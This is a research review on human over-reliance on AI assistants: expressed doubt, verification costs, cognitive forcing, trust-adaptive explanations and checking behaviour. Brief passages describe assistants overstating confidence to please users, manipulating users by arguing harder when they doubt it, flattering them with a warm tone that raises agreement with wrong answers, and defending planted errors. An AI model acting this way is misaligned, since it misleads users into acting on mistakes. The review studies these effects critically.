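If models cannot reliably tell which of their answers are wrong, they will sometimes express doubt about right ones. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of expressed doubt by asking 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and everyone could look things up. For some participants, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers added the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong.

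People got 63.9% of the questions right when the AI expressed no doubt. Accuracy rose to 72.8% when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, close to the 74.2% achieved by people without the AI. When the AI expressed doubt in general terms, accuracy was 67.9%, which was not a statistically significant increase. An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

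| Share of participants' answers that were right | AI answer without doubt | AI answer with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person group, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General group, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| General group, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Expressions of doubt reduced over-reliance in both groups and increased under-reliance by a smaller amount. First-person doubt may also have made people warier of the AI as a whole. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any doubt. In the general group, doubt mainly affected how people treated the answers that expressed it.

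These figures give a rough idea of when expressing doubt is worthwhile. First-person doubt produced 8.4 more right answers per 100 when the AI was wrong and 3.0 fewer when it was right. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, first-person doubt helps when more than about 26% of the answers it is attached to are wrong. For general doubt, the threshold is about 44%. Half the AI's answers were wrong in this experiment, so even random doubt helped. With an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, random doubt would do more harm than good, and developers would have to attach it to the answers most likely to be wrong. A much lower threshold makes sense when errors are dangerous and checking is easy.

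Expressions of doubt also encouraged some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they searched the internet for 34.1% of the questions with a doubtful answer and 23.0% of the others. But they were less willing to use the system in future, at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no doubt and 3.36 in the general group. The puzzle solvers likewise found advice less useful when it came with low confidence. A company that judges its assistant by user satisfaction therefore has a reason to make it sound more confident than it should.

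Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI system that overstated its confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, because people interpret probabilities poorly. This benefit is plausible when users give good advice too little weight, as many did in the experiments of Logg and colleagues. But Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that Vodrahalli's experiment did not examine how the effect changes over time. In their own game, people who had been misled by high confidence scores kept making smaller bets long after the scores had become reliable again. Users who get no feedback may never notice the exaggeration, and if so they will keep trusting the assistant and act on more of its errors.

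## Prompting users to check: pauses, warnings and the cost of verification

A user who believes an assistant's stated confidence of 95% still has to decide whether a 5% chance of error justifies checking the answer. That depends on how much harm an error would do and how long the check takes. Designers can influence the decision by making errors easier to spot, slowing users down, or warning them about a system's limits.

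### When a check pays

Under the rule given earlier, a check is worth doing when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time needed to fix it if missed, exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and a three-minute check finds every error. If a missed error takes 40 minutes to fix, the check saves an average of 2 minutes, so skipping it is reasonable. If a missed error takes 400 minutes to fix, the check saves an average of 20 minutes and is well worth doing. The break-even point is an error that takes 60 minutes to fix.

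Real checks miss some errors. If *p* is the chance of an error, *d* the share of errors that the check finds, *C* the cost of an undetected error and *k* the cost of the check, then checking pays when

$$p \times d \times C > k.$$

With a check that finds only half the errors, the break-even point in the example rises to 120 minutes.

As errors become rarer, users' habit of checking weakens, even if each error does as much harm as before. The table is based on the assumptions that an error wastes 400 minutes and that a three-minute check always catches it.

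| Error rate | Average saving per check | Checking time per error found | Chance that 50 checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 8% |
| 1% | 4 minutes | 5 hours | 61% |
| 0.5% | 2 minutes | 10 hours | 78% |

At an error rate of 1%, checking is still worth the time, though only just. Most people who check 50 answers at that rate will find no errors, and many will conclude that they are wasting their time. They would be right if the error rate were 0.5%. Fifty checks are likely to turn up no errors at either rate, so users can hardly tell from experience whether they should stop checking.

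### Making an error cheaper to spot

An explanation can help if it makes the check quicker. In the example with a 5% error rate, cutting the check from three minutes to 30 seconds lowers the break-even point from 60 minutes to 10.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

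The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, grids of 50 by 50 squares, which took the most effort to solve without help. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Some participants instead got the route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to follow. Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

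Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that over-reliance is not an inevitable bias. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

The mazes were a favourable test because a route that crosses a wall is always visibly wrong. A chatbot's argument for a wrong answer may have no such obvious flaw. A link to the exact sentence that supports an answer is more like the highlighted route, but the physicians who used CORA sometimes thought a passage supported a wrong answer.

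### Making people stop and think

Designers can also interrupt quick decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call features that do this cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

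In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people either made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The researchers compared the forcing designs as a group with the ordinary ones. They found no significant differences among the three forcing designs.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
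|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on these should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. The smaller rise implies that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell by roughly five points, from about 72% to 67%. Forcing people to think therefore seems to have made them reject some good advice too. This trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

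Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the evidence that people disliked these designs is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust in the system and willingness to use it often were not significantly lower. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

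The researchers also compared people who enjoy demanding thought with those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers, which named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) at choosing the ingredient to remove. The forcing designs seem to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but mainly those who enjoy demanding thought went on to find the best replacement.

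### Matching the prompt to the user's trust

A compulsory wait also delays people who would have checked anyway, or who already trust the system too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to avoid this by adapting the assistant to each user's current trust. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. For each problem, they decided alone, saw a simulated assistant's advice along with its stated confidence, and decided again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

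Trust after one problem strongly predicted reliance on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust level and the share of advice accepted at that level was between 0.80 and 0.95. That is far above the 0.425 in the language-model experiment that compared questionnaire answers with behaviour, but averaging everyone at the same trust level hides most of the differences between individuals.

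The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its advice when a user's trust was below 5, and reasons why the advice might be wrong when trust was above 8. The table compares users at these moments with users who got no such help. Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate.

| User's trust | Reduction in the error targeted | Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | Improvement in accuracy |
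|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under-reliance, 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance, 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The ranges cover doctors, lay people with a well-calibrated assistant, and lay people with an overconfident one. Giving the same explanations with every answer was less effective, and constantly giving supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced inappropriate reliance, but showing people with low trust an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice did little. The assistant did no extra thinking during that time, so the message gave them no good reason to trust it more. Users who saw supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and this wait may account for some of the benefit of the explanations.

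Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the science task with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group.

| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final decisions, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

At these moments of low or high trust, the rates of over- and under-reliance added up to 83.5% with the ordinary assistant and 68.2% with the adaptive one. A total of 100% would mean users could not tell right advice from wrong, so they distinguished the two better with the adaptive assistant. Most attempts to raise or lower trust do not have this effect.

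This method would be hard to use outside a laboratory. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which most users never do, and the assistant knew their trust only because they reported it each time. The researchers' estimates of trust from the record of earlier problems correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. High trust is also not always excessive, since a user who rates their trust in an excellent system at 9 out of 10 may be well calibrated and not need counter-arguments.

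The method can also be misused. A company could have its assistant argue harder whenever users doubt it, and leave out the counter-arguments when users trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

### Warning users about a model's limits

A warning before first use is simpler, since the system needs no information about the user. Ventura and colleagues tested this in an experiment with AI assessments of skin lesions. One group rated the 15 cases without first seeing any example assessments. Three other groups first saw two examples each. The AI was confident in both examples for one group, in neither for another, and in one of the two for the third. A fifth group also saw one example of each kind, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could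 greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

The warning had no clear effect on general trust in the system after the researchers controlled for participants' prior knowledge and attitudes. It had a modest effect on ratings of individual cases. Compared with people who had seen no examples, those who got the warning differed significantly in the calibration of their trust on only three of six measures of the AI's performance.

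Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, and the introductory information explained another 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of the cases, because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance, usually on the cases each person saw. Someone who rated every case at 70 would appear better calibrated with some sets than with others, without having learned anything from them. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductory information another 5.4%.

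Participants also had no way to act on the warning, because they saw fixed images. Someone using such an app at home could photograph the mole again from another angle and see whether the assessment changed. A warning is more useful when it suggests a quick check like this.

### What people report about checking

At work, people mostly decide for themselves when to check. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more (THE Journal, *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking*, 2025). Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted toward verifying information, integrating the AI's responses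 and overseeing the task.

These are self-reports, and the link between confidence and thinking is only a correlation. Workers may be most confident in AI on tasks where it rarely makes mistakes, and checking less on those tasks can be sensible.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without examining it carefully. Participants reported checking less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, and after the AI had succeeded repeatedly, much as the cost calculation would predict. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some knew at the time that they were skipping checks, while others realised it only afterwards. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

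Requiring approval does not ensure that people check. In Islam, Sami and colleagues' *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes with a system for reviewing scientific literature. It would not continue until the user had approved its search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. Even so, 35% of participants rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most were less trusting, and the average rating of 3.02 was the lowest among the survey's favourable statements. The survey did not measure how carefully participants read the material before approving it.

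### What browser records and mouse clicks reveal

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 participants six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered half of the questions wrongly. Each answer had a web search button next to it, and a browser extension recorded the pages that participants opened.

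Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened non-AI pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more opened these pages less, and people were more likely to check when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no difference. Participants knew that the extension was recording their visits, and the search button may have reminded them to check, so people at home probably check less.

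Half the participants had a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though just short of statistical significance, so warmth may make people more agreeable in general. This is bad for calibration, because a friendly tone doesn't indicate whether an answer is accurate.

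Opening ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily lead to the same mistake. Consulting another AI tool did predict higher accuracy, but mainly when the first chatbot was already right. In the formula, many of these checks had a low *d*.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people. Participants used a language model to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the model, and they examined how far those errors influenced participants' final answers.

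In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the model copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute, and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Reading the task carefully at the start was never among the behaviours linked to high over-reliance. In the ranking task, some people who over-relied switched back to the model for nearly every item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

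Some people hesitated for a long time, questioned the model, and then accepted its answer. The researchers had instructed the model to defend its errors, so questioning it was not a real check.

These patterns are correlations, and some are based on very few people (nine for hesitation). Participants also had to use the model and had only 15 minutes per task, which may have encouraged copying. If the patterns also appear in ordinary use, an assistant could use them to decide when to suggest a check, without repeatedly asking users how much they trust it.

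### Checks that miss the error

Programmers who work with coding agents often check the agent's code and still miss mistakes. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it visibly failed the tests provided, and on two it passed them but contained a hidden mistake. In the instructions, the researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

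Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 misses, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often of the wrong kind. One program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the hidden mistake in 35 cases. In five of these they did not recognise what it meant, and in four others they recognised the mistake but failed to fix it.

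If about 40% of checks lead to a fix, the break-even point in the example at the start of this section rises from 60 minutes to 150. A prompt to "check the code" might therefore achieve little, but one that lists untested requirements could help programmers find a larger share of the errors.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden mistake but missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the mistake. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that compare how much different workers say they think.

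After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of hidden mistakes, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check than before, but recognised the mistakes more often. The improvement may be due to practice as well as the feedback.

A visible failure also seems to have made people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If caution does fade this quickly, a prompt to check has to appear with the risky task, because one shown a task earlier may have lost its effect.
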